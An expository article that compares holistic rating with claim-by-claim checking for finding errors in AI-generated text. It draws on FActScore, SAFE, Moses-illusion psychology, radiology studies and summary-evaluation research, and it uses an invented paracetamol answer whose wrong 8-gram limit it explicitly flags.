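# Checking AI outputs claim by claim or judging them whole: which finds more errors

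## Two ways to look for errors, and why understanding an error type may not be enough

People can review an AI output, such as an answer to a medical question or a summary of a report, in two broad ways. Holistic judgement means reading the whole output and giving it one rating or verdict. Decomposition means splitting the output, or the standard it must meet, into parts and judging them one by one. Both methods are much older than AI. Teachers judge holistically when they read an essay through and give it a single grade, and surgical teams use decomposition when they go through a checklist before the first incision. AI researchers also use decomposition to score long texts. FActScore, for example, breaks a text into short factual claims and compares each with a source.

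A reviewer who checks an output claim by claim ought to find more errors than one who judges it whole. But checking each claim takes time and creates more chances to mark something correct as an error, and some errors don't lie in any single claim. It is also unclear how much this method helps the reviewers who matter most in practice, those who already understand a type of error but still miss it. Teaching them more about the error would do little, but a different way of looking might help. A model judge, meaning a language model that evaluates another model's output, can also use either method, though what helps a model may not help a person.

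### One answer judged three ways

Suppose someone asks a chatbot what to take for a fever and gets this reply: "Paracetamol relieves pain and lowers fever. Adults can take 1 gram every four to six hours, up to 8 grams in 24 hours. It is easier on the stomach than ibuprofen. See a doctor if the fever lasts more than three days." This reply is invented, and its daily limit is deliberately wrong. The usual maximum for an adult is 4 grams in 24 hours, and 8 grams can seriously damage the liver. Someone who took 1 gram every four hours would take 6 grams a day, which is over the real limit but under the false one.

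A holistic reviewer reads the reply, finds it clear and sensibly cautious at the end, and gives it four out of five. She may have taken a point off because she noticed the eight grams or because the style was abrupt, but nobody can tell which from the rating.

To decompose the reply, a reviewer breaks it into atomic claims, short statements that each carry one piece of information and can be checked separately. This reply has seven: the drug relieves pain, it lowers fever, the single dose is 1 gram, the interval is four to six hours, the daily maximum is 8 grams, the drug is easier on the stomach than ibuprofen, and a fever of more than three days calls for a doctor. She looks each one up, and six pass. The reply's factual precision, the share of its claims that the chosen source supports, is six out of seven.

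A third reviewer uses a checklist of questions written before anyone saw the reply. The questions are whether the reply gives the correct maximum daily dose, warns that many cold remedies also contain paracetamol, tells people with liver disease to ask a doctor first, and says when to seek help. The reply passes only the last. Two of the three failures are omissions, which the claim-by-claim reviewer could not find because the reply contains no claims about cold remedies or liver disease for her to check. They count against completeness, the share of the required content that an output contains. But if the reply had also said that paracetamol cures bacterial infections, none of the four questions would have caught the error, because whoever wrote the list did not foresee it.

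### Knowing an error and noticing it

Someone understands an error type if they can define it and recognise a labelled example. Every nurse understands what a wrong maximum dose is, and would agree at once that eight grams is one if a colleague pointed to the line. Detecting the error is a different skill, because the nurse has to notice it unprompted in a sentence that reads smoothly.

Proofreading gives some idea of the gap between being able to correct an error and finding it. Shafto (2015), in *Proofreading in Young and Older Adults*, gave 48 people passages of about 350 words, each with 24 planted errors of spelling, grammar or meaning. Half of the passages had the errors marked in bold italics, so readers only had to correct them, while in the other half readers had to find them first. They corrected 83% of the marked errors and 59% of the unmarked ones, with seven minutes for each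 passage, which was ample. They did worst on unmarked errors of meaning, such as "many" swapped with "few", finding and correcting 39% of them compared with 76% of unmarked misspellings. A false claim in a fluent AI answer is more like a swapped word than a misspelling.

The best-known laboratory case is the Moses illusion. In 1981 the psychologists Erickson and Mattson asked people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark. Most answered "two", although they could say that the Ark was Noah's when asked directly. They had also been warned that some of the questions would have something wrong with them. The psychologist Lisa Fazio writes in The Conversation that 80% missed the error in that question. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020) reports an average of 52.3% across the experiment's four trick questions. Psychologists call this failure to use relevant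 knowledge "knowledge neglect".

People might instead notice Moses and answer anyway out of politeness, or they might not know the story or not care. Speckmann and Unkelbach tested all of these explanations in four experiments with 914 participants. Their multiple-choice answers always included an option for unanswerable questions, so nobody had to play along, but people still gave the illusory answer about half the time. In the second experiment, they also checked each participant's knowledge afterwards with direct questions. Excluding the questions on which a participant lacked the relevant knowledge lowered the illusion rate only from 54% to 52%, so ignorance explained almost none of the illusion.

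Offering money had a slightly larger effect. In the third experiment, some students won 30 cents for each right answer and lost 30 cents for each wrong one, and could earn up to €12. They gave illusory answers to an average of 8.05 of the 20 trick questions, compared with 9.58 for students with nothing at stake, a reduction of 16%. Yet Speckmann and Unkelbach found no significant effect of the payments on the number of correct answers, so the students did not become clearly better at saying what was wrong.

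### What reduces the misses

The leading explanation is partial matching. Readers don't compare every word of a sentence with memory; they check the general meaning and move on if it fits closely enough. They miss the error when Moses replaces Noah because the two have so much in common, but hardly anyone accepts a question about the animals that Nixon took aboard. Context also matters. *Moses and the Ark* (Büttner, 2002), a doctoral thesis that tabulates two decades of these experiments, lists one by Barton and Sanford that asked people where the survivors of a crash should be buried. When the crash involved a plane, between 26% and 46% spotted the absurdity, depending on the wording; when it involved a bicycle, between 73% and 93% did. Burial fits the idea of a plane crash, so most readers missed the problem with the word "survivors". An erroneous "eight grams" in an otherwise sound paragraph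 about doses in grams is a similar error, because it also fits its context.

If partial matching causes people to miss errors, drawing attention to the wrong word should help, and it does. In one experiment in Büttner's table, Brédart and Modolo used sentences of the form "It was Moses who...". People accepted 9.2% of the false statements when the wrong word was in that position and 34.1% when another word was. Underlining and capitals had a similar effect, with 13.5% accepted when they fell on the wrong word and 31.7% when they fell elsewhere. Instructions that stressed accuracy over speed lowered the rate from 32.9% to 18.3%. Erickson and Mattson turned their questions into statements for people to mark true or false, with the wrong name at the front, and the illusion rate fell to 26.5%. This is close to what a claim-by-claim reviewer does when she takes a claim out of its paragraph and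 asks only whether it is true. However, the experiment also changed the position of the name, so the drop can't be attributed to the true-or-false format alone.

Some of the gain from emphasis may also be illusory. When Kamas, Reder and Ayers put words in capitals, part of the improvement came from people being more willing to call any question faulty, rather than being better at telling which ones were. A reviewer who becomes more suspicious of everything will catch more errors but also object to more correct sentences.

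Expertise helps people catch more errors, but not all of them. Cantor and Marsh (2017), in *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion*, had graduate students in biology and history watch for errors in questions from both fields. The students missed fewer errors in their own field, but they still missed some there, even when the experimenters had bolded and underlined the erroneous words, so they probably hadn't just skipped over those words. This is the most discouraging of the findings for anyone who hopes that specialist reviewers will reliably notice errors.

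Extra time has a modest effect. In *Moses illusions, fast and slow*, Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys (2025) first made people answer within five seconds while holding a pattern of crosses in memory, then let them think for as long as they liked. In the first experiment, accuracy on the trick questions rose from 20.4% to 35.9%, while accuracy on the unaltered versions was about 90% at both stages. Even under time pressure, people who fell for a trick question were less sure of their answer than people who answered a sound one, which suggests they had partly noticed the problem. Unlike a single overall rating, a form with a line for each claim gives a reviewer a place to record such a faint doubt, though whether people would use it that way is a guess.

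A reader's purpose and expectations also affect how many errors she finds. In the proofreading experiments of *Lexical Stress and Linguistic Predictability Influence Proofreading Behavior*, people told to focus on understanding the text had a detection rate for misspellings about 10 percentage points lower than people told to look for errors. Bottoms, Eslick and Marsh (2010) report in *Memory and the Moses illusion* that people catch more distortions when distortions are common. If this carries over to AI outputs, reviewers of a very reliable system would be the most likely to miss an error, because after long runs of correct answers they stop expecting a wrong one.

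The finding most relevant to decomposition comes from readers of short stories containing false facts. Fazio writes in The Conversation that when readers judged whether each sentence contained an error, they caught about 30% of the errors, though they should have caught at least 70% given what they knew. Going sentence by sentence made them consider every sentence but did not ensure that they compared each one with what they knew.

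Related experiments test whether readers later repeat or believe false facts from a story, which is not the same as noticing them, but the results are compatible. In *Learning errors from fiction* (2006), general warnings did not change how much students relied on the stories, but having students press a key at each error they detected reduced that reliance without eliminating it. In *Reducing reliance on inaccurate information* (2013), Rapp, Hinze and colleagues found that readers made substantially fewer mistakes later when they had to correct the inaccuracies as they read. Having to act on each error seems to help more than being told to be careful. None of these experiments used AI outputs, and trivia questions differ greatly from a page of clinical advice. They show that ordinary readers can miss errors even when they know the correct facts, but not how often this happens in professional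 review.

### Three ways to miss an error

A reviewer may let an error through because she never examined the part that contains it, because she examined that part but didn't recognise the fault, or because she saw the fault but let the output's other qualities outweigh it in her verdict. We can call these skipped, unrecognised and outweighed errors. This distinction is meant to help in reading the cases that follow and is not a tested theory. We also can't tell the three types apart from a count of missed errors alone.

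Its nearest precedent is in radiology, where Kundel, Nodine and their colleagues recorded doctors' eye movements as they looked for nodules in chest X-rays. They classed a miss as a search error if the doctor's eyes never landed on the nodule, a recognition error if they rested on it only briefly, and a decision error if they stayed on it longer. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* reports that, with a cut-off of 600 milliseconds between the last two types, about 30% of the misses were search errors, 25% recognition errors and 45% decision errors. *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”* points out that a single cut-off may misclassify some misses, since some abnormalities take longer to recognise than others. But the share of search errors does not depend on the cut-off, and it implies that the doctors' eyes had landed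 on roughly 70% of the nodules they missed.

The radiologists' search errors correspond to skipped errors. Their recognition and decision errors both count as unrecognised errors, because in both cases the doctor looked but did not conclude that there was a nodule. Outweighed errors have no counterpart in these studies, because radiologists don't discount a nodule in one lung when the other lung is healthy. Reviewers of prose often do something similar when they give four stars to a well-written answer that contains a mistake.

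Splitting an output into parts could in principle eliminate skipped errors, if the parts cover the whole output and the reviewer judges each one. Omissions are the exception, because a reviewer can't examine a part that is missing. The reviewer can find them only by checking the output against a list of what it should contain.

Checking claim by claim has mixed prospects for catching unrecognised errors. Taking a claim out of its paragraph removes some of the context that made it seem right. A checklist item can also supply the correct standard, so a reviewer asked "Is the daily maximum 4 grams?" only has to compare the figures. With a bare claim, she still has to remember the right figure, and readers who checked sentence by sentence often failed to do so, catching 30% of the errors. Shafto's bold italics don't show how well a claim list would work, because they marked a particular place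 as wrong, whereas a list draws equal attention to true and false claims.

Whether checking claim by claim helps with outweighed errors depends on how the reviewer combines her verdicts. If she averages them, six good claims can still outweigh a dangerous one, as they did in her overall impression.

### Counting errors and adding up verdicts

The detection rate, or sensitivity, is the share of the errors present that a reviewer finds. A false alarm is a correct part that the reviewer marks as an error. Comparing methods requires both the detection rate and the number of false alarms, because a reviewer who marked everything as an error would have a detection rate of 100%. In Speckmann and Unkelbach's second experiment, participants marked an average of 6.46 of 20 trick questions as unanswerable, a detection rate of about 32%. They also marked an average of 0.46 of 20 sound questions as unanswerable,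 a false-alarm rate of about 2%.

Inter-annotator agreement measures how closely different raters' judgements of the same material match. It doesn't measure accuracy, though the two are easy to confuse. Two nurses who both accept the eight-gram ceiling agree completely, and so do people who all answer "two" to the question about Moses, but all of them are wrong. Aggregation is the rule that turns verdicts on the parts into a verdict on the whole.

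That rule strongly affects how an answer with one serious error is judged. If a longer answer makes 30 claims and one of them gives a wrong dose, averaging the verdicts gives 29 out of 30, or 97%, which most people would take to mean the answer is nearly perfect. An answer whose only error was the date of the drug's discovery would also score 97%. Under the rule "fail if any claim fails", the answer with the wrong dose would fail, which is presumably what a patient would want. The answer with the wrong date would fail too, unless the rule applied only to claims that could hurt someone.

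The strict rule is only as good as the checker's record on true claims. Suppose that she wrongly flags 5% of them, and that each such mistake is independent of the others. The chance that all 29 true claims come through clean is 0.95 multiplied by itself 29 times, or about 0.23:

1 − 0.95²⁹ ≈ 0.77

She therefore raises at least one false alarm about 77% of the time. Even if she caught every wrong dose and so rejected every bad answer, she would also reject about 79% (1 − 0.95³⁰) of faultless answers with 30 claims. To keep the chance of a false alarm over 29 true claims below 10%, she could flag no more than about 0.36% of true claims, which would be very hard for anyone.

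Treating the checker's mistakes as independent is a simplification, because one misread source can cause several wrong verdicts at once. When false alarms cluster like this, fewer answers contain any, but the average stays the same, at only 1.45 per answer (5% of the 29 correct claims). If the checker also finds the wrong dose, she flags on average two or three of the 30 claims. A colleague who receives the list of flagged claims can recheck them in a few minutes and strike out the false alarms, but would have to start from the beginning if given only the word "fail".

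## Factual-precision scoring: checking a long answer one claim at a time

The reviewer who looked up seven claims about paracetamol was doing by hand what FActScore does to biographies. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) measured how much of a long text a trusted source supports. They argued that a single true-or-false verdict is too coarse even for one sentence. ChatGPT's sentences at the time contained 4.4 pieces of information on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. In the paper's opening illustration, the source supports two thirds of the claims in one biography and a tenth of those in another, but a rule requiring every claim to be supported would score both zero.

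### From a biography to a score

Min and colleagues picked 183 people with Wikipedia pages, some famous and some obscure, and asked three AI systems for a biography of each. After setting aside refusals, they used InstructGPT, an OpenAI model, to split each biography into atomic claims. Human annotators corrected its lists, splitting claims further in 18% of cases and merging them in 34%. Other annotators labeled each claim "supported" if English Wikipedia backed it, "not supported" if Wikipedia contradicted it or had no evidence for it, and "irrelevant" if it had nothing to do with the person or built on an earlier claim that failed.

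The score of one biography is its factual precision:

f(y) = (1/|A|) × Σ 1[C supports a]

Here y is the biography, A is its list of claims, |A| is the number of claims, and C is the source. The term in square brackets is 1 if the source supports claim a and 0 otherwise. A system's FActScore is the average of f(y) over all the biographies it wrote, excluding refusals.

One sentence from the annotated data, about the singer and actress Ylona Garcia, lists three television programmes in which she has supposedly appeared. It yields eight claims, paraphrased here:

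| Claim | Label |
|---|---|
| Garcia has been on several television programmes | Supported |
| She took part in *ASAP* | Supported |
| The title *ASAP* is short for *All-Star Sunday Afternoon Party* | Supported |
| *ASAP* is a television programme | Supported |
| She took part in *Wansapanataym Presents: Annika PINTAsera* | Not supported |
| *Wansapanataym Presents: Annika PINTAsera* is a television programme | Irrelevant |
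| She took part in *Maalaala Mo Kaya* | Not supported |
| *Maalaala Mo Kaya* is a television programme | Irrelevant |

The annotation procedure calls for removing irrelevant claims from the biography before anyone checks them. That would leave six claims, four of them supported, for a score of 67%. Keeping all eight in the denominator gives 50%. The published results match the second method. For ChatGPT, Min and colleagues report 50.0% supported, 27.5% not supported, 8.3% irrelevant and 14.2% refusals. Excluding only the refusals leaves 85.8%, and dividing 50.0 by 85.8 gives the published score of 58.3%. Excluding the irrelevant claims too would have raised that score to 64.5%, and the score of PerplexityAI, a system with web search, from 71.5% to about 85%.

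The example also shows the effect of giving every claim equal weight. Two of the four supported claims only explain what *ASAP* is. Of the four claims about Garcia's career, two are supported and two are not.

The score assumes that every claim carries equal weight, that nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim, and that the source does not contradict itself. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the method, restates all three assumptions. Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because they fit these assumptions fairly well. Even there, the score does not account for missing content or for true statements reordered so that they mislead.

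### How reliable were the people?

The claims were labelled by freelancers who advertised fact-checking as a skill and had passed a two-hour qualification test. They earned $15 to $25 an hour, and each biography cost $4 to annotate. An average biography contained 26 to 41 claims, so each claim cost 10 to 15 cents. If wages made up the whole cost, $4 paid for 10 to 16 minutes of work, so the annotators can't have spent much more than half a minute on a typical claim. They saved some time by checking all three systems' biographies of the same person together.

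Two annotators labelled the same 10% of the data. They agreed on 96% of InstructGPT's claims, 90% of ChatGPT's and 88% of PerplexityAI's. Agreement was lower for the more accurate systems. PerplexityAI often copied text from search results, and its errors could be subtle. In one biography, a baseball player's Pitcher of the Week award became Pitcher of the Year.

Min and colleagues examined the disagreements and attributed about 70% to claims that were open to debate. For example, annotators could disagree about whether someone who sold metal detectors but did not invent them counts as "an inventor". Another 21% were annotator mistakes. In a separate check of 30 PerplexityAI claims labelled "not supported", three labels were wrong, typically because the supporting evidence was on a page other than the person's own.

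People who check one claim at a time with the source open still make mistakes. It is harder to tell how many errors they miss, because rechecking "not supported" labels can only uncover false alarms. Any missed errors are among the claims labelled "supported". Comparing two annotators' labels also won't reveal mistakes they both made. The study can't show whether splitting the biographies into claims helped annotators find a larger share of the errors, because nobody in it rated the biographies whole.

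The scores, now dated, were 42.5% for InstructGPT, 58.3% for ChatGPT and 71.5% for PerplexityAI. ChatGPT's score fell from about 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure, and all three systems were less accurate towards the end of a biography than at the beginning. A reviewer who loses concentration halfway through would therefore read least carefully where errors were most common.

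### Handing the checking to a model

Human checking cost $4 a biography, which Min and colleagues could not afford for every new system, so they also built model judges to label the claims. For each of the three systems, their best judge came within 2 percentage points of the human score. But an average can be accurate even when many verdicts are wrong, because missed errors and false alarms cancel out. When ChatGPT judged PerplexityAI's biographies using retrieved Wikipedia passages, its overall score was off by only 0.8 points, but its F1 for identifying individual unsupported claims was 65.8 out of 100. F1 combines the detection rate with the share of flagged claims that are in fact unsupported, and it is high only when both are high. Such a judge may rank systems fairly well, but a reviewer correcting a particular answer needs accurate individual verdicts.

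Wei, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Long-form factuality in large language models*, checked claims against web search results instead of Wikipedia. Their method, SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), uses a language model to split an answer into claims, rewrite each one so that it makes sense alone, and discard those that don't bear on the question. The model then runs several Google searches for each remaining claim and decides whether the results support it.

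Wei and colleagues ran SAFE on about 16,000 claims that FActScore's annotators had already labelled. It agreed with the human label on 72% of them. They then worked out the right answer for a random sample of 100 disagreements, and found that SAFE was right in 76 cases and the human annotator in 19. SAFE cost about $0.19 per answer, compared with $4 for human annotators.

Taken at face value, these results imply that at least 23% of the annotators' labels were wrong, because annotators were wrong in 81 of the 100 sampled disagreements and disagreements made up 28% of all claims. The corresponding figure for SAFE is about 7%. Both figures are minimums because the audit did not cover claims on which SAFE and the annotator agreed, and they could both have been wrong about some of those.

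However, carelessness alone can't explain a human error rate of 23%. If two annotators each made independent mistakes on 23% of claims, choosing between two labels, they would agree only about 65% of the time (0.77² + 0.23²), but they agreed about 91% of the time. Most of the supposed errors must therefore have had a shared cause, possibly the annotators' instructions. They had to judge claims by Wikipedia, while SAFE and the auditors could use the whole web. An annotator who found no trace of a true claim in Wikipedia was right to mark it "not supported", but the audit would count that as a mistake. Min and colleagues had searched the web for 30 ChatGPT claims about little-known people that Wikipedia didn't support, and found support for three. At that rate, gaps in Wikipedia would explain only a few of the 23 percentage points. Different ideas of what makes a claim irrelevant may explain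 some of the rest.

The audit has other weaknesses. Its sample of 100 gives the 76% figure a margin of error of about eight points either way, and the people who built SAFE judged who was right. The audit is good evidence that human labels of single claims contain more errors than the agreement between annotators suggests, but weak evidence of how many more.

### Faults that come from splitting

A checker can also go wrong because the list of claims is faulty. In *Decomposition Dilemmas*, Hu, Long and Wang (2024) examined texts that model judges had assessed correctly as a whole but wrongly after the texts were split into claims. They found four kinds of fault in the lists: missing key details or logical links, vague claims, simple facts broken into too many redundant pieces, and changes in meaning.

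One of their examples is a paragraph about the Sukhoi Su-57, a Russian fighter aircraft, which ends with the statement that the aircraft's success will depend on several factors. The splitting instructions from FActScore produced the claim "One factor is its performance in combat situations", which omits what it is a factor in. VeriScore, a splitter designed to extract only verifiable claims, left out the factors. Losing the logical links between claims can do more damage. Suppose a text states that a company recalled a drug because two patients died. Split into "the company recalled the drug" and "two patients died", it would pass even if the company actually recalled the drug because of a misprinted label.

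Hu and colleagues then measured how splitting affected the balanced accuracy of several model judges. Balanced accuracy is the average of a judge's accuracy on supported texts and its accuracy on unsupported texts, so guessing scores 50%. On short claims from Wikipedia, FActScore's splitting raised the score of a weak judge, AlignScore, from 54.8% to 56.9%, but lowered that of a stronger one, MiniCheck, from 80.0% to 71.1%. On longer ChatGPT answers, it lowered GPT-4o-mini's score from 65.3% to 57.9%. When a model first found and repaired faults in the list of claims, GPT-4o-mini scored 67.0%, so those faults probably caused most of the loss.

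They explain the pattern as a trade-off. Let A(whole) be a judge's accuracy on the undivided text and A(part) its higher accuracy on a simple claim. Let e be the chance that poor evidence misleads it when it checks the whole text once, and E the larger chance that something goes wrong across all the splitting and searching. Splitting pays off when

A(part) × (1 − E) > A(whole) × (1 − e)

Hu and colleagues did not measure e or E, but invented numbers can show how the formula works. Suppose e is 5% and E is 15%. A weak judge whose accuracy rises from 60% on whole texts to 75% on simple claims goes from 57% to 64% overall. A strong judge whose accuracy rises only from 85% to 90% falls from 81% to 77% overall, because the small gain doesn't make up for the extra noise. If people behave the same way, specialists would gain less from splitting than novices and lose more from a bad list of claims.

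The length of the text also matters. Hu and colleagues joined sentences into longer passages and varied the number of pieces they split them into. Splitting helped with the longer passages up to a point, after which more pieces made the judge worse. The judge did best when there were no more pieces than sentences, whereas FActScore's annotators had to check about four claims per sentence.

How an answer is split into claims also affects its score, even when every verdict is correct. In *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024) applied several splitting methods to the same biographies and got a different FActScore with each. The average number of claims per biography that were faithful to the original sentences ranged from 20.0 to 42.3, with about 32 for FActScore's own method. For example, the sentence about Ylona Garcia scored 67% with irrelevant claims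 dropped, but a splitter that did not list the two facts about *ASAP* would leave four claims, two of them supported, and a score of 50%. Two FActScores are therefore comparable only if the same splitter was used for both.

### Matching the evidence to the claim

Even a perfect list of claims is of little use if the checker can't find evidence for each one. Min and colleagues examined 30 wrong verdicts by ChatGPT, their best judge of individual claims. In 70% of them, the retrieved passages contained no direct evidence either way. In another 17%, the right passage was there, but other passages led ChatGPT to the wrong verdict. ChatGPT had the right passage and simply misjudged the claim in only one case.

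Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*. They split 399 complex rumours posted on Twitter during breaking news events into 1,169 sub-claims. Annotators read news articles from around the time of each event, labelled each sub-claim and highlighted the sentences that justified the label. The model Qwen3-14B then judged whether each rumour was true or false. In one condition it received the highlighted sentences next to the sub-claim they concerned, and in another it received the full set of evidence repeated after every sub-claim. The results below are macro-F1 scores, which average the F1 for true and false rumours and have a maximum of 1.

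| What the judge received | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| The whole rumour with all the evidence | 0.564 |
| Sub-claims with repeated evidence and correct labels | 0.587 |
| Sub-claims with matched evidence and correct labels | 0.627 |
| Sub-claims with repeated evidence, no labels | 0.581 |
| Sub-claims with matched evidence, no labels | 0.549 |

Akhter and colleagues conclude that splitting helps only when the evidence matches each sub-claim and the labels are reliable. The second condition is hard to meet. In the best row of the table, the judge was told which parts of the rumour were true and only had to combine them. Without those labels, it scored slightly lower with matched evidence than it did on the unsplit rumour. When Qwen3-14B predicted the labels itself, it scored about 0.60 with matched evidence and 0.43 with repeated evidence, so matching still limited the damage from wrong labels.

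Most systems use repeated evidence because matching evidence by hand is slow. Without labels, it brought no benefit on two other collections of claims. The score barely changed on a set of claims about COVID-19 and fell from 0.755 to 0.688 on MMM-Fact, a large collection drawn from several fields.

For a human reviewer, matched evidence would mean a form that shows each claim beside the relevant passage. She would not have to rely on memory, just as she wouldn't with a checklist item that states the correct dose. But someone would have to find the passages first, and she could come to believe a false claim if a passage were badly chosen. Akhter and colleagues leave open whether such material would help fact-checkers or just give them more to read.

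### Claim-by-claim scoring in 2026

The approach is still widely used, though models now usually split the text and check the claims. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, applied FActScore's grading to biographies by five models released in 2024 and 2025. Gemini 2.5 Flash split the biographies into claims and compared them with Wikipedia. The share of claims it graded as correct ranged from 65% for GPT-4o mini to 79% for GPT-4o. These figures are not comparable with the 2023 scores, because Bouchard and colleagues left out subjective claims and used a model instead of human annotators. When the same model graded whole sentences, it marked only 35% to 53% as correct, as one would expect, since one wrong claim can make a whole sentence incorrect.

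They also extended the method beyond biographies, to 400 questions about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains, on which the five models got 68% to 74% of their claims right. But they mainly wanted to find likely errors without using any source. They asked each model the same question ten more times and checked whether each claim from its original answer reappeared, on the theory that invented claims vary more between answers than correct ones. For biographies, the best of these methods ranked a correct claim above an incorrect one 73% to 80% of the time, depending on the model. The best methods for whole sentences ranked a correct sentence above an incorrect one 65% to 72% of the time. The comparison is not quite fair, because a sentence can be wrong in more ways than a claim, but it suggests that smaller units make errors easier to locate, at least for a model.

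Splitters have improved as well. Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, trained a small model to split text into claims that suit the judge. The model first checks whether a sentence contains anything checkable, then rewrites the sentence to make sense alone, notes any logical links that the claims must preserve, and writes the claims. Training rewarded claims that were clear and complete and that led the judge to the right verdict. Human evaluators rated its claims highly, including for faithfulness to the original sentence.

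Across six tests, the new splitter produced an average of 8.1 claims per text, compared with 22.9 for FActScore's instructions. The judge reached a macro-F1 of 71.8% with the shorter lists and 65.5% with the longer ones. Cutting the number further did not help, since a rival method that averaged only 1.7 claims did about as badly as FActScore's. A person given eight claims instead of 23 would have almost two thirds less to check. But 71.8% is a modest score, and more faithful splitting can't correct a judge's wrong verdicts on well-written claims.

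## Machine-written summaries and translations rated whole or part by part

None of the studies of factual-precision scoring had people judge the same texts both whole and part by part. Researchers who evaluate summaries and translations have come closer, because they rely on human ratings to compare systems and have had to work out how to collect them.

### What an overall rating leaves out

The simplest way to judge a chatbot's answer is to ask people for a single score. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) studied which faults such a score reflects. They collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by four language models. One group of crowdworkers rated each text from 1 to 5 by whatever standard they thought important. A second group answered ten yes-or-no questions about each text, including whether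 it was factually wrong, repeated itself or refused a reasonable request.

Hosking and colleagues then estimated how far each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusals lowered it most, while factual errors and misstatements of the source material lowered it much less. The first group may have noticed false statements and judged them outweighed by other qualities, or may never have noticed them. If the second group overlooked many factual errors, the estimated effect of such errors would be too small, whatever the first group thought.

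A second experiment suggests that the crowdworkers did overlook many errors. Hosking and colleagues generated 1,500 more texts, using hidden instructions to make the models sound assertive or cautious, or write in complex or simple language. Crowdworkers again marked errors, and the three researchers carefully checked 300 of the texts. The table gives the share of texts in which each group found a factual error, excluding refusals.

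| Style requested | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

The crowdworkers reported errors at about one eleventh of the researchers' rate in assertive texts and more than half of it in cautious texts. These ratios only approximate detection rates, because the researchers checked only some of the texts and some of the crowdworkers' marks may have been false alarms. The researchers also knew what they were testing and had only about 60 texts in each style, so the differences between styles are less certain than the finding that crowdworkers reported fewer errors overall. Even so, the crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in the assertive texts, which by the researchers' count had about twice as many errors as the cautious ones.

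These crowdworkers had a separate question about factual errors, and their instructions told them to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. But the question, "Is the response factually incorrect?", covers the whole text, so they judged factual errors separately from other errors without checking the text part by part. Their pay also suggests that they looked up few facts. They received £0.60 for checking a pair of texts and typically earned over £13 an hour, which implies less than three minutes for two texts with seven error questions each. They probably missed many of the errors because they didn't check for them.

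Asking crowdworkers separate questions about a text did not keep their judgements independent. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed them a text that a model had written for a different request. Being irrelevant doesn't make a text less true, but the crowdworkers marked these texts as factually wrong and self-contradictory more often than the others. A bad first impression had apparently affected their answers to specific questions.

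Looking for particular errors first also seems to change what an overall rating measures. The people who checked for errors gave an overall score at the end, and for almost every error type their scores followed the errors more closely than the scores of people who had not been asked to check.

### The same summaries, whole and clause by clause

In *LONGEVAL*, Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023) compared ratings of whole summaries with ratings of their parts, using the same 120 summaries. Some were of science-fiction stories from the SQuALITY collection, and the rest were of biomedical articles from PubMed. The summaries averaged a little over 200 words, and the stories were about 5,000 words long. Raters judged faithfulness, meaning whether the summary's content appeared in the source or was clearly implied by it.

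In the whole-summary condition, three people each gave the summary one rating. In the other condition, three people each labelled every clause as faithful or not, and the summary's score was the percentage of clauses labelled faithful. The clauses were like atomic claims but a little coarser, because Krishna and colleagues split sentences at conjunctions and punctuation. They measured agreement by the standard deviation of a summary's three scores on a 100-point scale, so a smaller number means closer agreement.

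| Summaries | Rated whole | Rated clause by clause |
|---|---|---|
| SQuALITY stories | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| PubMed articles | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| PubMed articles, with copying restricted | 11.7 | 9.3 |
| Average | 14.0 | 7.8 |

For the third row, the researchers stopped the models from copying long phrases from the article. Rating by clause helped least there, perhaps because a reworded clause is harder to match with its source.

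Both methods ranked the systems in the same order. This supports whole ratings only weakly, because each ranking had just three entries, one of them the human-written summaries. Rating whole outputs was quicker and identified the same best system, though with less certainty.

The two conditions also differed in who did the rating, not only in the unit of judgement. The whole ratings of the stories came from an earlier project and used a scale of 1 to 100, while those of the biomedical articles used a five-point scale. One step on a five-point scale equals at least 20 points out of 100, so the spread is already about 10 if two raters give a four and the third gives a five.

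### Close scores can hide different errors

It is tempting to conclude that people who check clause by clause find more errors, because their scores agree more closely. Much of that agreement can come from averaging. Suppose that raters never open the source and flag each clause at random with a probability of 10%. A summary of this length has roughly 25 clauses. Their scores would average 90, with a standard deviation of

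√(0.1 × 0.9 / 25) = 0.06

or 6 points. That is slightly less than the 6.8 points that real raters achieved on the stories, even though these imaginary raters know nothing about the summary. A score built from many small verdicts varies little because the accidents in them tend to cancel out.

Two raters can give identical scores without agreeing on a single error. If a summary has 20 clauses, and one rater flags two of them while the other flags two others, both score it 90%. We have to compare their labels clause by clause to see whether they found the same errors.

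Krishna and colleagues also compared their raters' labels clause by clause. All three raters gave the same label to 82% of the clauses in the story summaries and 74% of those in the biomedical ones, compared with the 25% expected from coin-flipping. So they mostly agreed about where the errors were, and their scores weren't close just because of averaging. But three people can still overlook the same error, and the people who rated whole summaries did not say which errors they had seen, so we can't tell from these labels which method found more.

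In *Real-World Summarization*, Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025) describe a case where two sets of annotations contained similar numbers of errors but often marked different passages. A language model had written short promotional descriptions of hotels for the travel site trivago, and two crowdworkers checked each one, marking any passage that the hotel's full description did not support. For hotels with longer descriptions, one set of marks contained 176 errors and the other 154. Treating one set as correct gives the other an F1 of only 0.34 out of 1, even when any overlap counts as a match and the type of error is ignored. F1 falls to 0.20 when the type must also match.

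Many of the marks were also wrong. Experts at the company examined 60 and found no error in 32. Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that workers marked facts as unsupported when they couldn't quickly find them in a long description. Only 24% of the workers passed the attention checks, although the researchers had run three pilot studies and offered a bonus for passing. The researchers judged two of the 28 real errors serious enough to make customers demand compensation or to damage the company's reputation.

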